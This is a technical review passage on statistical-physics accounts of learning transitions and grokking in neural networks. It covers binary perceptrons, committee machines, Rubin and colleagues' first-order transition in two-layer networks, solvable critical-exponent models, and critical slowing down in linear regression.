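Haussler and colleagues also give an example where the natural scale is log N. A student has to find out which of N yes-or-no conditions an input must meet, and the teacher accepts every input. A random input violates about half of the remaining conditions, and the student can discard those because the teacher accepted the input. With about a million conditions, roughly 32 are left after 15 examples, and a student that still imposed them all would reject nearly everything. After 25 examples, most likely none are left. The transition is at log₂ N examples, or 20 in this case. The transition always spans a handful of examples, so its width relative to log₂ N shrinks very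 slowly, and going from a thousand conditions to a million only halves it. If the teacher rejects every input instead, the same student has a gradual learning curve.

A full proof for the perceptron came only in 2017, when Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues showed in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula is correct for a broad class of single-layer models. They evaluated the formula numerically for binary weights and found a first-order transition at α ≈ 1.249, close to Györgyi's value. When some weights are zero and the rest are drawn from a normal distribution, the error declines smoothly.

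### The gap between the transition and what algorithms achieve

The proof concerns the best possible use of the data, with unlimited computing time. Barbier and colleagues also analysed a fast algorithm, generalized approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. In the infinite limit, they could calculate exactly how the overlap between the estimated weights and the teacher changes with each iteration. The algorithm can converge only to points where the free energy is stationary. It starts with little overlap with the teacher, so it stops at the poorly generalizing state whenever that state exists.

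As a result, it reaches perfect generalization only above α ≈ 1.493. Researchers had already found a spinodal there in an early replica calculation, but they did not connect it to algorithms. Between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, the data determine the teacher, but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that none exists. According to earlier work, metastable states persist up to about 1.628 and would trap methods based on random sampling below that value.

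Other algorithms have difficulty in much the same range. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four that can solve the binary perceptron outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. Below the window, they find one of very many students that fit the examples but generalize imperfectly, while above it only the teacher fits.

The gap is wider for a perceptron whose answer depends on whether the weighted sum is far from zero, in either direction. If the cutoff makes both answers equally common, the best possible error drops from 50 percent to zero at α = 1. No rule with binary weights and yes-or-no labels could be learned exactly from fewer examples, because each label carries at most one bit. Message passing needs α ≈ 1.566 to learn the rule. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on this task, and it learned the rule only approximately, even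 with considerably more examples and many more iterations.

A learning curve measured by running an algorithm may therefore drop sharply in the wrong place, at the end of a metastable state instead of at the point where the two phases are equally probable.

### Committee machines

The networks in grokking experiments have continuous weights. A perceptron with continuous weights has a smooth learning curve, but adding hidden units can make the curve discontinuous. The standard model for this was the committee machine, a network whose output is the majority vote of its K hidden units, each of which is a perceptron.

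*Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, by Schwarze and Hertz, analyzes a committee student learning from a committee teacher as K and N both go to infinity, with K much smaller than N. If the hidden units have separate inputs, the committee behaves much like a single perceptron, with a smooth learning curve for continuous weights and a jump for binary weights. At T = 1, the jump is at α = 1.98 and the spinodal is at α = 3.56.

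A test of the binary case used a committee with 9 hidden units and 75 inputs. Training examples were gradually added in one set of runs and gradually removed in another. The two curves formed a hysteresis loop around the predicted transition, which is direct evidence of a first-order transition, although at only one size.

If all hidden units share the same inputs, the error drops abruptly even with continuous weights. Swapping two hidden units leaves the committee's decision unchanged, so with few examples each student unit has the same small overlap with every teacher unit. The error levels off at about 21 percent once the number of examples is comparable to the number of inputs N. Each student unit can align with its own teacher unit only when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, K·N. This alignment, called specialization, happens discontinuously, and the error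 drops with it.

The unspecialized state remains metastable no matter how many examples one adds, so there is no spinodal at which the student is sure to leave it, as there is in the binary perceptron. A student that starts in this state takes a time exponential in N to escape. These calculations used an approximation that is exact only at high temperature, but Schwarze and Hertz later confirmed the first-order transition with the replica method in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*. In their simulations of binary committees with 5 and 15 hidden units, runs at higher temperature followed the predicted transition, while low-temperature runs stayed trapped in the unspecialized state.

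They also tried backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, which does not generally lead to thermal equilibrium. The network had 45 inputs and 3 hidden units with smooth outputs. Averaged over 50 runs, the error fell rather smoothly to zero as the number of examples grew. But the individual runs split into two groups, with some stuck in the unspecialized state and others specialized and close to the teacher. Coexistence of two phases would produce this kind of split, which is not visible in the average.

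A single network's learning curve can also have several jumps. Kinzel describes a committee of three binary perceptrons that learns from a single perceptron at high temperature. One member suddenly matches the teacher perfectly. With more examples, a second member does so too, and the error becomes zero because two votes out of three are a majority. The third member ends up with no overlap with the teacher, since that leaves its weights the most freedom.

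In a parity machine, the output is the product of the hidden units' answers instead of their majority. With two or more hidden units, the student can fit all its training examples and still perform at chance on new ones until α passes a critical value. This happens even though the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights.

Some learning transitions are continuous. In Kinzel's example, a student looks for the direction separating two overlapping clouds of unlabelled points. The student's overlap with the true direction is zero until the number of points per dimension reaches a critical value. It then grows continuously from zero, as the magnetization of a magnet does when it cools below its critical temperature. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, the curve was rounded at the transition instead of having a sharp corner.

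Specialization can also be continuous. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) studies committees that add up their hidden units' outputs instead of voting. The error falls to a plateau before a second-order transition to specialization, both in narrow students and in those with more hidden units than inputs. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) also reports a second-order transition for ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative. A plateau followed by specialization therefore does not establish that a transition is first-order.

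### Wider and deeper networks

The committees of the 1990s were narrow, with far fewer hidden units than inputs. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to two-layer networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. Both the number of weights and the number of examples they consider are then of order d². The student is given the teacher's architecture and combines all possible weights according to how well they explain the data. This gives the lowest achievable error, but the student still specializes only when there is enough data.

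In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues added more layers and found that each layer has its own specialization transition, and that the layers nearest the input specialize first. Within a layer, some neurons specialize before others. The order parameters are still overlaps between the student's weights and the teacher's.

Simulations with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units tested the theory for two-layer networks. The simulated networks reached the lowest achievable error, while a model with fixed random features did worse despite having about three times as many parameters. But the simulations started close to the teacher's weights, so the agreement confirms that the specialized state exists without showing that training would find it. Whether practical algorithms find it depends on the teacher, particularly on whether its output weights are discrete.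 When they fail, they get stuck in worse solutions that the theory also predicts.

A learning curve can consist of many such transitions and still look smooth. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), the hidden units of the teacher contribute to its output with different strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, in decreasing order. With n examples, the student can learn the strongest k_c of these features, and its error is of order

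k_c·d/n + (v²  summed over the features it has not learned).

The first part is the remaining error in the features the student has learned, and the second is the error from features it has not learned at all. If the feature strengths fall off as a power law, the best achievable error also falls as a power law as data grows, even though the student learns each feature in a sharp transition. A smooth overall learning curve is therefore no evidence against sharp transitions in individual features.

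### Number of examples and training time

All of these results describe learning curves in which, at each number of examples, the student has already reached equilibrium or uses its data optimally. Barbier and colleagues say that their theory does not cover how learning occurs during training. A jump in the learning curve therefore does not directly explain grokking, which is a delay over the course of training.

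The binary perceptron does not reproduce the delay seen in grokking, where a network stops making training errors long before it generalizes. At high temperature, the training and generalization errors are equal in the infinite limit, so they drop together. At zero temperature and above the transition, only the teacher fits every example, so a student stuck in the poorly generalizing state still makes training errors. The parity machine combines perfect training accuracy with chance performance on new inputs, but below its critical α this is the equilibrium state, and more training would not change it.

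Metastability is the more promising link. If a network starts in a poorly generalizing state and must cross a barrier to leave it, the wait depends very strongly on the amount of data. In the high-temperature perceptron with N = 1,000, increasing a from 1.70 to 1.9 lowers the exponent in the escape time from about 55 to 18. Power and colleagues also found that the delay depends steeply on the amount of data. But a barrier is only one possible reason for such a dependence, and plateaus in on-line learning, where each example is used once, arise without any free energy.

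Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, tried to bring training time into the equilibrium picture by treating it as a temperature. In their model of deep learning, stopping early corresponds to a high temperature and training longer to a low one. At a fixed amount of data, longer training could then move a network across a phase boundary, much as lowering T raises a = α/T in the perceptron. They present the model as qualitative and caution against applying it too broadly to realistic networks, which have many more interacting settings. The model also requires the network to be close to equilibrium at each effective temperature, which is hard to reconcile with a state that takes exponentially long to leave.

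## A first-order transition derived for two-layer networks

Rubin and colleagues connected the theory of such transitions to grokking. They derived a first-order transition for two-layer networks with continuous, trainable weights in both layers, and checked one of their two models against trained networks of several sizes. The transition occurs in networks trained to equilibrium, as the noise, the amount of data or the width changes, so its connection to a delay during training is indirect.

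### Training to equilibrium

In the model that they tested, the student has N hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = a₁·erf(w₁·x) + … + a_N·erf(w_N·x),

where erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The teacher's answer depends on x only through its component z = w*·x along one direction w*, a vector of length 1:

y = z + ε·(z³ − 3z).

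The cubic part, z³ − 3z, is uncorrelated with the linear part, so a network can learn one without the other.

The networks train by Langevin dynamics. Their weights move down the gradient of the squared error and the weight decay, while random noise keeps pushing them about. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, and the probability of a set of weights is proportional to

exp(−(squared error on the training set)/(2σ²) − (weight-decay penalty)).

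The noise variance σ² acts as a temperature. This distribution is also called the posterior, because the same formula describes Bayesian inference that assumes small weights and noisy labels.

### The action for a single neuron

The posterior is intractable because it covers all the network's weights at once. Rubin and colleagues simplify it with the adaptive-kernel approach, a mean-field method that Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel developed earlier. The network's output is a sum over many neurons, so it hardly depends on any single one. The method therefore replaces two quantities with their averages. One is the kernel, which measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to any two inputs. The other is the remaining error r(x), the difference between the teacher's answer and the student's average output.

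With these averages fixed, the hidden neurons become independent of each other, and all of them follow the same distribution. The negative logarithm of this distribution, which physicists call the action, is

S(w) = d·|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/(2Nσ⁴))·(sum of r(x)·erf(w·x) over the training examples)².

The constants σ_w² and σ_a² set how large the input and output weights can be under weight decay. Low action means high probability. The first term favours small weights, and the second favours neurons whose response is correlated with the remaining error. But the remaining error depends on what the neurons do, so the two must be consistent. One guesses r, computes how the neurons respond and the error they leave, and repeats until r stops changing. The mean-field equation for a magnet has the same circular form, with the magnetization on both sides.

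The method becomes exact as a network grows wider and its output weights shrink, a limit known as mean-field scaling. Small output weights make the hidden neurons adapt to the task, whereas in an ordinary infinitely wide network they stay almost as they were at random initialization. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, explain that the method's error shrinks as 1/χ, where χ is the factor by which the variance of the output weights is reduced. Under mean-field scaling, χ grows in proportion to the width.

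### Why a separate valley appears

Rubin and colleagues next replace the sum over training examples by an average over all possible inputs. The remaining error then has just two components, b times the linear part of the teacher and c times the cubic part. For large d, the only property of a neuron that still matters is its overlap with the teacher,

Φ = w·w*,

which is the order parameter. The action becomes d·S(Φ), with

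S(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)·(Φ²/D)·(b − 2cΦ²/D)²

and D = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ². All the other settings enter through the effective interaction

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the data or halving the noise variance quadruples u, and doubling the width halves it.

The input dimension d multiplies the action as the number of spins does in a magnet, so for large d nearly all neurons sit at the lowest points of S. At small u there is only one such point, at Φ = 0. A neuron with a small overlap responds almost linearly to z and can reduce only the linear error. At a larger overlap, erf begins to level off, which gives the response a cubic component. If ε is negative, this component has the same sign as the teacher's, so a neuron far from Φ = 0 can reduce the cubic error too. As u grows, two further valleys therefore form, one at a positive and one at a negative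 overlap. (The sign makes no difference, because the output weight can be negative as well.)

For ε = −0.3, the new valleys become as deep as the central one at u ≈ 30.2. With the experiment's settings, the new valleys are then at overlaps of about ±0.7, according to the formulas. At that point, the network has learned about 70 percent of the linear part and almost none of the cubic part.

### Droplets

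The theory has three regimes:

- **One Gaussian.** All neurons fluctuate around zero overlap. Their distribution can stretch along the teacher's direction, which is a gradual kind of feature learning.
- **A mixture.** Some neurons fluctuate around zero and others around the new valleys.
- **A mixture without the old state.** The central valley is no longer among the deepest, and practically every neuron has specialized.

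Rubin and colleagues explain why the mixture exists over a range of u, not just at one point, by comparing it with water vapour. If one compresses vapour in a cylinder, the pressure rises until droplets form. Further compression condenses just enough vapour to keep the two phases in balance, because if all of it condensed at once, the pressure would drop and the droplets would evaporate again. In the network, the remaining error drives neurons to specialize, and each neuron that does so reduces the error. The specialized neurons correspond to the droplets, although they do not form a connected region as real droplets do. Their number adjusts so that the valleys stay level.

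This feedback affects what an experimenter should look for. A single neuron's overlap jumps from near 0 to near 0.7, but the network's average output does not jump, because the specialized neurons take over gradually as u rises. In the infinite limit, the average output has a kink at the start of the mixed phase. The two phases also coexist among the neurons of one network, whereas in the binary perceptron and the committee machines a whole network is in one phase or the other, so coexistence appears as two groups of training runs. A test that looks for two such groups could therefore miss a transition of the kind Rubin and colleagues describe.

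Their derivation for the cubic teacher is meant to be exact only up to the transition, and they extend the formula heuristically just beyond it. The full sequence of three regimes comes from their other model.

### Modular addition

For addition modulo a prime p, the student's hidden neurons square their summed input, and the training set contains all p² pairs. Adding a constant to the inputs, or multiplying them by a nonzero constant, turns the task into a relabelled copy of itself. Because of these symmetries, the average remaining error is always a multiple of the target, so it can be described by a single number, *a*. The magnitude of *a* is 1 when the network has learned nothing and 0 when it has learned the task completely.

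The action also splits into separate terms for each frequency of the weights, which are the frequencies of the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. If Φ now stands for the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, the action for that frequency is p·S(Φ), with

S(Φ) = Φ − u·a²·Φ² + (γ/3)·Φ³ and u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴).

The first term comes from ordinary weight decay and doesn't depend on u, so a neuron without this frequency, at Φ = 0, is always in a valley. The competing valley therefore has to appear some distance away, which makes the transition first-order.

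The last term is an additional weight decay that Rubin and colleagues chose in order to keep the frequencies separate. It penalizes the sixth power of each frequency's strength in the weights. Without this term, the action for a given error a would fall without limit at large Φ, leaving no second valley for neurons to settle in. Using a further approximation, they report qualitatively similar results for a sixth-power penalty on the weights themselves. The usual grokking set-up has neither penalty, only ordinary weight decay. The extra term affects the position and depth of the second valley but not the barrier next to Φ = 0.

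For N = 1,000 and p = 401, the mixed phase begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, the magnitude of a falls from 1 to about 0.7. The droplet picture suggests why the decline is gradual. The valleys stay level only if u·a² hardly changes, and u is proportional to 1/σ⁴, so the remaining error, a, has to shrink roughly in proportion to the noise variance, σ².

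These figures come from numerically solving the equation for a, not from training networks. Rubin and colleagues note that the specialized neurons in their theory match the cosine-shaped weights that Gromov found in trained networks in 2023. This match supports their description of the specialized state, but it does not test the order of the transition or how it changes with p. Such a test would take a lot of compute, because in their limit doubling p requires a network sixteen times as wide.

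### The experiment at four sizes

Rubin and colleagues tested the cubic teacher at several sizes, starting with N = 700, d = 150 and n = 3,000. To scale up, they multiplied the width and the number of examples by a factor β, multiplied the input dimension by √β, and divided σ_a² by √β, which leaves u unchanged. At each size they trained 200 networks, at least four on each of 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs.

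The table shows the approximate sizes. The last column gives the height of the barrier between the valleys at the transition, calculated from the formula above as d times the peak of S.

| β | Width N | Input dimension d | Examples n | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 88 | 53 | 375 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 350 | 106 | 1,500 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 700 | 150 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 212 | 6,000 | 2.1 |

As the networks grew, the onset of cubic learning became sharper near a noise variance of 0.18. The onset is predicted there because u reaches 30.2 at that value. The measured distribution of overlaps also approached the predicted one, including its rare, large overlaps. The measured distribution was estimated from 140,000 neurons, in 200 networks of 700 neurons each.

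This experiment is better evidence than a steep training curve because it has a size variable, an order parameter and a predicted transition point. The test is still fairly coarse, since the listed noise variances are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and the measurements only place the transition between 0.15 and 0.2. The paper reports no susceptibility or Binder cumulant.

The barrier is also low at every size tested. Even in the largest networks, an overlap at the top of the barrier is about one-eighth as probable as one at the bottom of a valley. Lowering that ratio to one in a thousand would require a d of about 700, which means roughly 15,000 hidden neurons and more than 60,000 examples. The two groups of neurons are therefore poorly separated in the experiment, and the claim of a true discontinuity depends on the theory being right about larger networks.

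The result also depends on which quantities go to infinity. If only the width does, u goes to zero and no neuron specializes. The network then behaves like a Gaussian process, a method with fixed features, which would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part at d = 150. The finite network began to learn it with 3,000 examples, because it could reuse the direction it had found from the linear part.

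### From the transition to grokking

The control parameters in this theory are the noise, the number of examples and the width, not time. They determine which equilibrium the network reaches, but the theory doesn't describe how the network gets there.

The solvable limit also has no memorization, because it replaces the training examples with an average over all inputs, which makes training error and test error the same. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out" the generalization gap seen in grokking. In the modular model, the network trains on the complete table, so there are no held-out pairs to test it on. The theory therefore describes a change between two kinds of internal representation, neither of which fits the training data while failing on new data.

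To restore the gap, they ran a separate experiment with only 600 examples, a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2) and a noise variance of 0.05. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million epochs. Since u rises as the network gets narrower, they varied the width to drive the transition. At N = 2,800 the distribution of overlaps had a single valley, and at N = 1,400 and N = 700 it had two more.

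The narrowest networks also grokked. Their test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. Progress on the cubic part slowed on the training data but continued on the test data.

The same networks showed both specialization and delayed generalization, which is the paper's most direct evidence for a connection between the two. But d was 150 throughout, so this experiment does not show whether the drop over time sharpens with size. The theory also does not predict when the drop should occur. The delay could be the time neurons take to cross a barrier, but Rubin and colleagues do not calculate that time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies such a mechanism in a different model.

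Rubin and colleagues describe first-order transitions as a potential mechanism of grokking, and call this a conjecture. Two of them were similarly cautious two years later in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025). That paper summarizes the earlier result as a first-order transition in equilibrated networks as the amount of data increases, and mentions only a potential link to grokking.

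### Reports of hysteresis

Some later descriptions claim more than the original paper. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* credits Rubin and colleagues with "demonstrating hysteresis". It also describes their two minima as memorization and generalization, which exchange stability as regularization or training time increases.

The original paper never mentions hysteresis. Measuring it would require lowering the noise in a trained network, raising it again and comparing the two curves, as Schwarze and Hertz did with the number of examples in a committee machine. Rubin and colleagues instead trained networks long enough to reach equilibrium at each setting. Hysteresis would have meant the networks were not in equilibrium, and the comparison with the theory would have failed. With barriers as low as those in the table, noise would probably erase any hysteresis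 quickly.

The two minima also differ from those in the later description. They belong to the distribution of a single neuron, which either ignores the teacher's direction or aligns with it.

### Larger networks and other limits

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* extends the theory with a simpler argument that predicts only how quantities scale. The argument starts from the probability that a random network matches the target. The number of examples needed is proportional to the negative logarithm of this probability, so it grows as the probability shrinks.

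Suppose M of a layer's N neurons specialize on the teacher's direction. Aligning them adds a penalty of about M·d, because each neuron has to find one direction among d. Relying on a few specialized neurons to produce the whole output adds another penalty of about N/M. The total, M·d + N/M, is lowest at M = √(N/d), where it is proportional to √(N·d). If the width N grows in proportion to d, this minimum is proportional to d, and so is the number of examples the network needs.

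Experiments with two-layer networks and a purely cubic teacher agreed with both predictions. Quadrupling the width doubled the number of specialized neurons, halving their share of the layer. Because these droplets become rarer in wider networks, an average over all neurons would be a poor order parameter.

For three-layer networks, the paper reports that the onset of learning becomes sharper as d grows, and that the curves for different sizes collapse onto one curve when plotted against the number of examples divided by d. Both can be true only if the collapse is approximate, because an exact collapse would give the rise the same relative width at every size, as in a crossover.

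Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that for a broad class of networks under mean-field scaling, infinite width doesn't let a network learn anything that finite networks can't. For inputs made of d values of +1 or −1 and networks of fixed depth, a family of targets is learnable at infinite width from a number of examples polynomial in d if and only if it is learnable at a width polynomial in d. They prove this by picking a limited number of neurons from the infinite network and showing that these can reproduce its output on every input. The result makes mean-field scaling a more credible guide to finite networks, but it doesn't imply that the learning curves have a transition, because gradual and abrupt learning can both take a polynomial number of examples.

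An independent calculation without mean-field scaling also produces a discontinuous transition. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) analyse the same setting as in their later work on specialization, where the width is proportional to d and the number of examples to d². Before it specializes, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. The unspecialized and specialized states each remain metastable past the point where the other becomes more probable.

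Whether this transition exists depends on the network's details. With normally distributed weights, it occurs for ReLU units (at about 5.5·d² examples when the width is d/2) but not for units that square their input. Rubin and colleagues do find a transition with squaring units, but for modular addition and with the extra weight decay.

The simulations by Barbier and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption that training reaches equilibrium. For some teachers, the common training algorithm Adam could approach the specialized state from a random start, but the time it needed seemed to grow exponentially with d.

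Ringel and colleagues accept that slow diffusion and barriers could keep Langevin training from reaching equilibrium, but report good agreement in practice for quantities such as the network's output. Low barriers would help explain why the experiment with the cubic teacher agreed with equilibrium theory. At d = 2,000, however, the barrier at the transition would be about 20, and the time to cross it would contain a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. Training runs of realistic length could then fail to show the transition even if it were perfectly sharp at equilibrium.

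The order of the transition in grokking also remains disputed. Bi and colleagues list this first-order theory alongside studies that derive critical behaviour in other solvable models and studies that attribute grokking to slow, glass-like relaxation without a phase transition.

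## Solvable grokking models with critical exponents

In a few very simple models, unlike in the equilibrium theories above, one can solve the equations of gradient descent and calculate the test error throughout training. Some of these models generalize late, and physicists have used them to link grokking to critical points. They have found two singularities, one in training time and one in the ratio of input dimensions to training examples.

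### A threshold that moves into a gap

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, begin with the task of classifying points on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of ε and negative ones to the left of −ε, with a gap between them. The density of examples falls exponentially with distance from the gap. The student has a single parameter, a threshold b, and labels a point positive if it lies to the right of b. Any threshold inside the gap classifies every point correctly.

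Training reduces the squared error by gradient descent in continuous time. With equally many examples of each class, this gives db/dt = x̄ − b, where x̄ is the mean of all training inputs, so

b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)·e^(−t).

Suppose the threshold starts far to the right. It then misclassifies the positive examples between ε and b. Half of all examples are positive, so the test error is

E = ½·(1 − e^(−(b − ε))),

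which is about (b − ε)/2 when b is close to ε. If x̄ lies inside the gap, the threshold crosses the edge at a definite time t_c, moving at speed ε − x̄. Just before that time,

E ≈ ½·(ε − x̄)·(t_c − t),

and afterwards E is exactly zero. With ε = 1 and x̄ = 0.7, for instance, the error is 3.2 percent at 0.2 time units before t_c and 1.6 percent at 0.1 units before. It vanishes as the first power of the remaining time, so the critical exponent is 1. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order phase transition, with the test error as the order parameter and training time as the control parameter.

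The training error vanishes earlier, when the threshold passes the positive training example closest to the gap. If that example lies at ε + s, the delay is

t_G = ln((ε + s − x̄)/(ε − x̄)).

With ten examples per class, s is typically about 0.1, and in the case above the delay is only 0.29. Žunkovič and Ilievski accept that nobody would call this grokking. To make the delay visible, they moved all training examples five units away from the gap, which raised the delay to about 2.9. The chance of drawing twenty examples that all lie at least that far out is e^(−100). With more training examples, s and the delay both shrink towards zero, but the error still vanishes linearly at t_c, so the singularity doesn't depend on grokking.

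They also calculate what they call the grokking probability, the chance that a random training set leads to zero test error in the end, with or without a delay. This requires x̄ to lie inside the gap. For two examples per class, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 + 2g)·e^(−4g),

where g is the effective class gap. Without regularization, g equals ε. A gap of 0.4 gives 1 − 1.8·e^(−1.6), or about 0.64, while a gap of 0.04 gives only 0.08. Weight decay of strength w multiplies ε by 1 + w, which hardly helps if the gap is tiny. L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the parameter, adds its strength to the gap instead, so it works even when ε is close to zero.

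### Two balls and a thin cap

In the second model of Žunkovič and Ilievski, the examples of each class fill a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The centres of the two balls lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance ε from it, with ε greater than 1 so that the balls don't touch. The student is a perceptron whose dividing plane passes through the origin, and training rotates the plane.

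As long as the plane cuts into the balls, it misclassifies the piece it cuts off from each. Just before the plane leaves a ball, this piece is a thin cap of height δ. The base of the cap has a radius of about √(2δ) and extends in D − 1 dimensions, so its size is proportional to δ^((D−1)/2). Multiplying by the height gives a volume proportional to δ^((D+1)/2). The plane rotates at a finite speed, so δ is proportional to the remaining time, and

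E ∝ (t_c − t)^((D+1)/2).

In three dimensions the exponent is 2, so halving the remaining time quarters the error. The exponent depends only on how the data are distributed near the edge of the ball. If the data density diverges near the edge as d^(−ξ), where d is the distance from the edge, the exponent falls to (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2. Regularization and the starting weights affect only the prefactor.

The singularity weakens as the dimension increases. With D = 128, which Žunkovič and Ilievski use in an example, the exponent is 64.5. In that dimension, a plane halfway between the centre and the edge of a ball cuts off less than a billionth of the ball's volume. Any realistic test set would show zero error long before t_c.

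For this model they estimate the delay in the limit of many training examples. It has two typical lengths, because the weight along the line between the centres settles quickly and the other weights settle slowly. When the slow weights determine the outcome, the delay is

t_G = ln(ε⁴/(ε⁴ − 1)) / (2·(w + 1/(D + 2))),

where w is again the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay shortens it, as in grokking experiments, and it grows without bound as the balls approach each other. But typical training sets don't produce noticeable grokking here either.

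### Reducing a cellular automaton to a few dimensions

Both models leave out feature learning and assume a fixed, small number of dimensions. Žunkovič and Ilievski connect them to a many-body problem through rule 30, a cellular automaton. It acts on a row of cells, each either −1 or +1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The student has to predict the next value of every cell in rows of any length.

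Their student is a tensor network. For each cell, it multiplies together small d × d matrices, one for every cell to the left, and does the same for the cells to the right. It then combines the two products with the cell's own value into a list of 2d² numbers, which a perceptron classifies. This maps a row of any length, even an infinite one, to a point in a space of fixed dimension. With suitable matrices, the two classes are separable in that space, as in the ball model.

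This map is central to Žunkovič and Ilievski's case for a phase transition. In the standard theory of the perceptron with continuous weights, every input contributes to the answer, and the error falls only gradually. If the rule is local, the problem with infinitely many cells reduces to a few dimensions, and the error can reach exactly zero at a finite time. Žunkovič and Ilievski therefore attribute grokking to the locality of the rule. They compare averaging over infinitely many test examples to averaging over all configurations of a magnet.

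To test the exponent, they drew random 2 × 2 matrices, kept those for which perfect classification was possible, and trained only the perceptron. The table compares the measured exponents with the values the formula (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2 gives for their estimates of D and ξ.

| Random map | Effective dimension D | Edge exponent ξ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
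| 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Žunkovič and Ilievski instead compare the values of ξ and find two of the three reasonably close. The agreement is rough, and the derivation assumes ξ is below 1, whereas all three estimates are above 1.

When the matrices pass on only the exact values of the two neighbours, the error jumps from 1/4 to zero, because the neighbours have four possible combinations and the last one learned accounts for a quarter of all cases. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a first-order transition. But the training set already contains all eight possible inputs, so training and test error reach zero at the same time and there is no grokking.

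When they trained the matrices as well, delayed generalization became typical. The theory no longer applies to this nonlinear model, but they fitted exponents to the average of about 1,000 runs per setting. The exponents were 2.0 to 2.8 without regularization, about 0.8 to 1.1 with weight decay and about 0.7 with L1 regularization. Before averaging, they shifted each run in time so that all runs first reached zero test error at the same moment, which means the average reaches zero there by construction. Afterwards the error became non-zero again and fluctuated, so zero error was not a stable phase. In the regularized models, the drop kept nearly the same shape when d increased from 10 to 40, so it didn't sharpen with model size.

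### A singularity in time

The exponents of the threshold and ball models are exact, and the error is non-analytic at t_c, but a physical phase transition requires more. For example, as a knife moves out of an orange at constant speed, the volume on the far side of the blade shrinks as the square of the remaining time and is zero afterwards. This is the ball model in three dimensions, with the same exponent, but the orange does not undergo a phase transition.

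The infinite limit also has a different effect here than in a magnet, where it turns a smooth curve into a singular one because the spins interact. Test examples don't interact, and each one becomes correct when the plane passes it. The error on a finite test set therefore falls in steps, which merge in the infinite limit into a smooth curve with one singular point at the end, where the plane reaches the edge of the data. If the classes had normal distributions, which have no edge, the error would never reach zero and there would be no exponent.

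Infinitely long rows of cells are a more physical limit, but once the map has turned them into a distribution in a few dimensions, no other quantity needs to grow. Training time is also not a control parameter in the physicists' sense. "Phase transition" here means that an error reaches zero at a definite time, with an exponent set by the edge of the data distribution.

### Critical slowing down in linear regression

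A transition in the usual kind of control parameter can also cause a delay that, unlike the wait in a metastable state, involves no barrier. Near a continuous transition, the valley where a system settles becomes flatter, so the force pulling the system back to equilibrium weakens. Physicists call the resulting delay critical slowing down. In the mean-field magnet, under the simplest relaxation rule, the settling time diverges at Tc in the same way as the susceptibility.

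*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows the same kind of delay in linear regression. A linear teacher with d weights labels N normally distributed inputs, and a linear student learns from these labeled examples by gradient descent. Both d and N go to infinity while the ratio λ = d/N stays fixed.

The student's error along any direction shrinks at a rate proportional to how much the training inputs vary in that direction, so it shrinks slowest where they vary least. Error in these slow directions adds little to the training loss but counts fully in the test loss, because new inputs vary equally in all directions, so the test loss falls later than the training loss.

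For λ below 1, the smallest variance is (1 − √λ)². Late in training, both losses decay at the rate 4η(1 − √λ)², where η is the learning rate, and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)². It therefore reaches any given low level later by

Δt = ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

At a learning rate of 0.01, the delay is about 700 steps for λ = 0.5, 56,000 for λ = 0.9 and 10.5 million for λ = 0.99. Close to the threshold at λ = 1, it diverges as the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, times a logarithm. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions agree with the theory.

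Levi and colleagues conclude that the sudden rise in accuracy is an artifact of the accuracy measure, not a transition in which the student switches from memorization to understanding. They count an answer as correct when its squared error falls below a small cutoff, so accuracy rises sharply when the loss passes that cutoff. The loss itself decays smoothly through that point.

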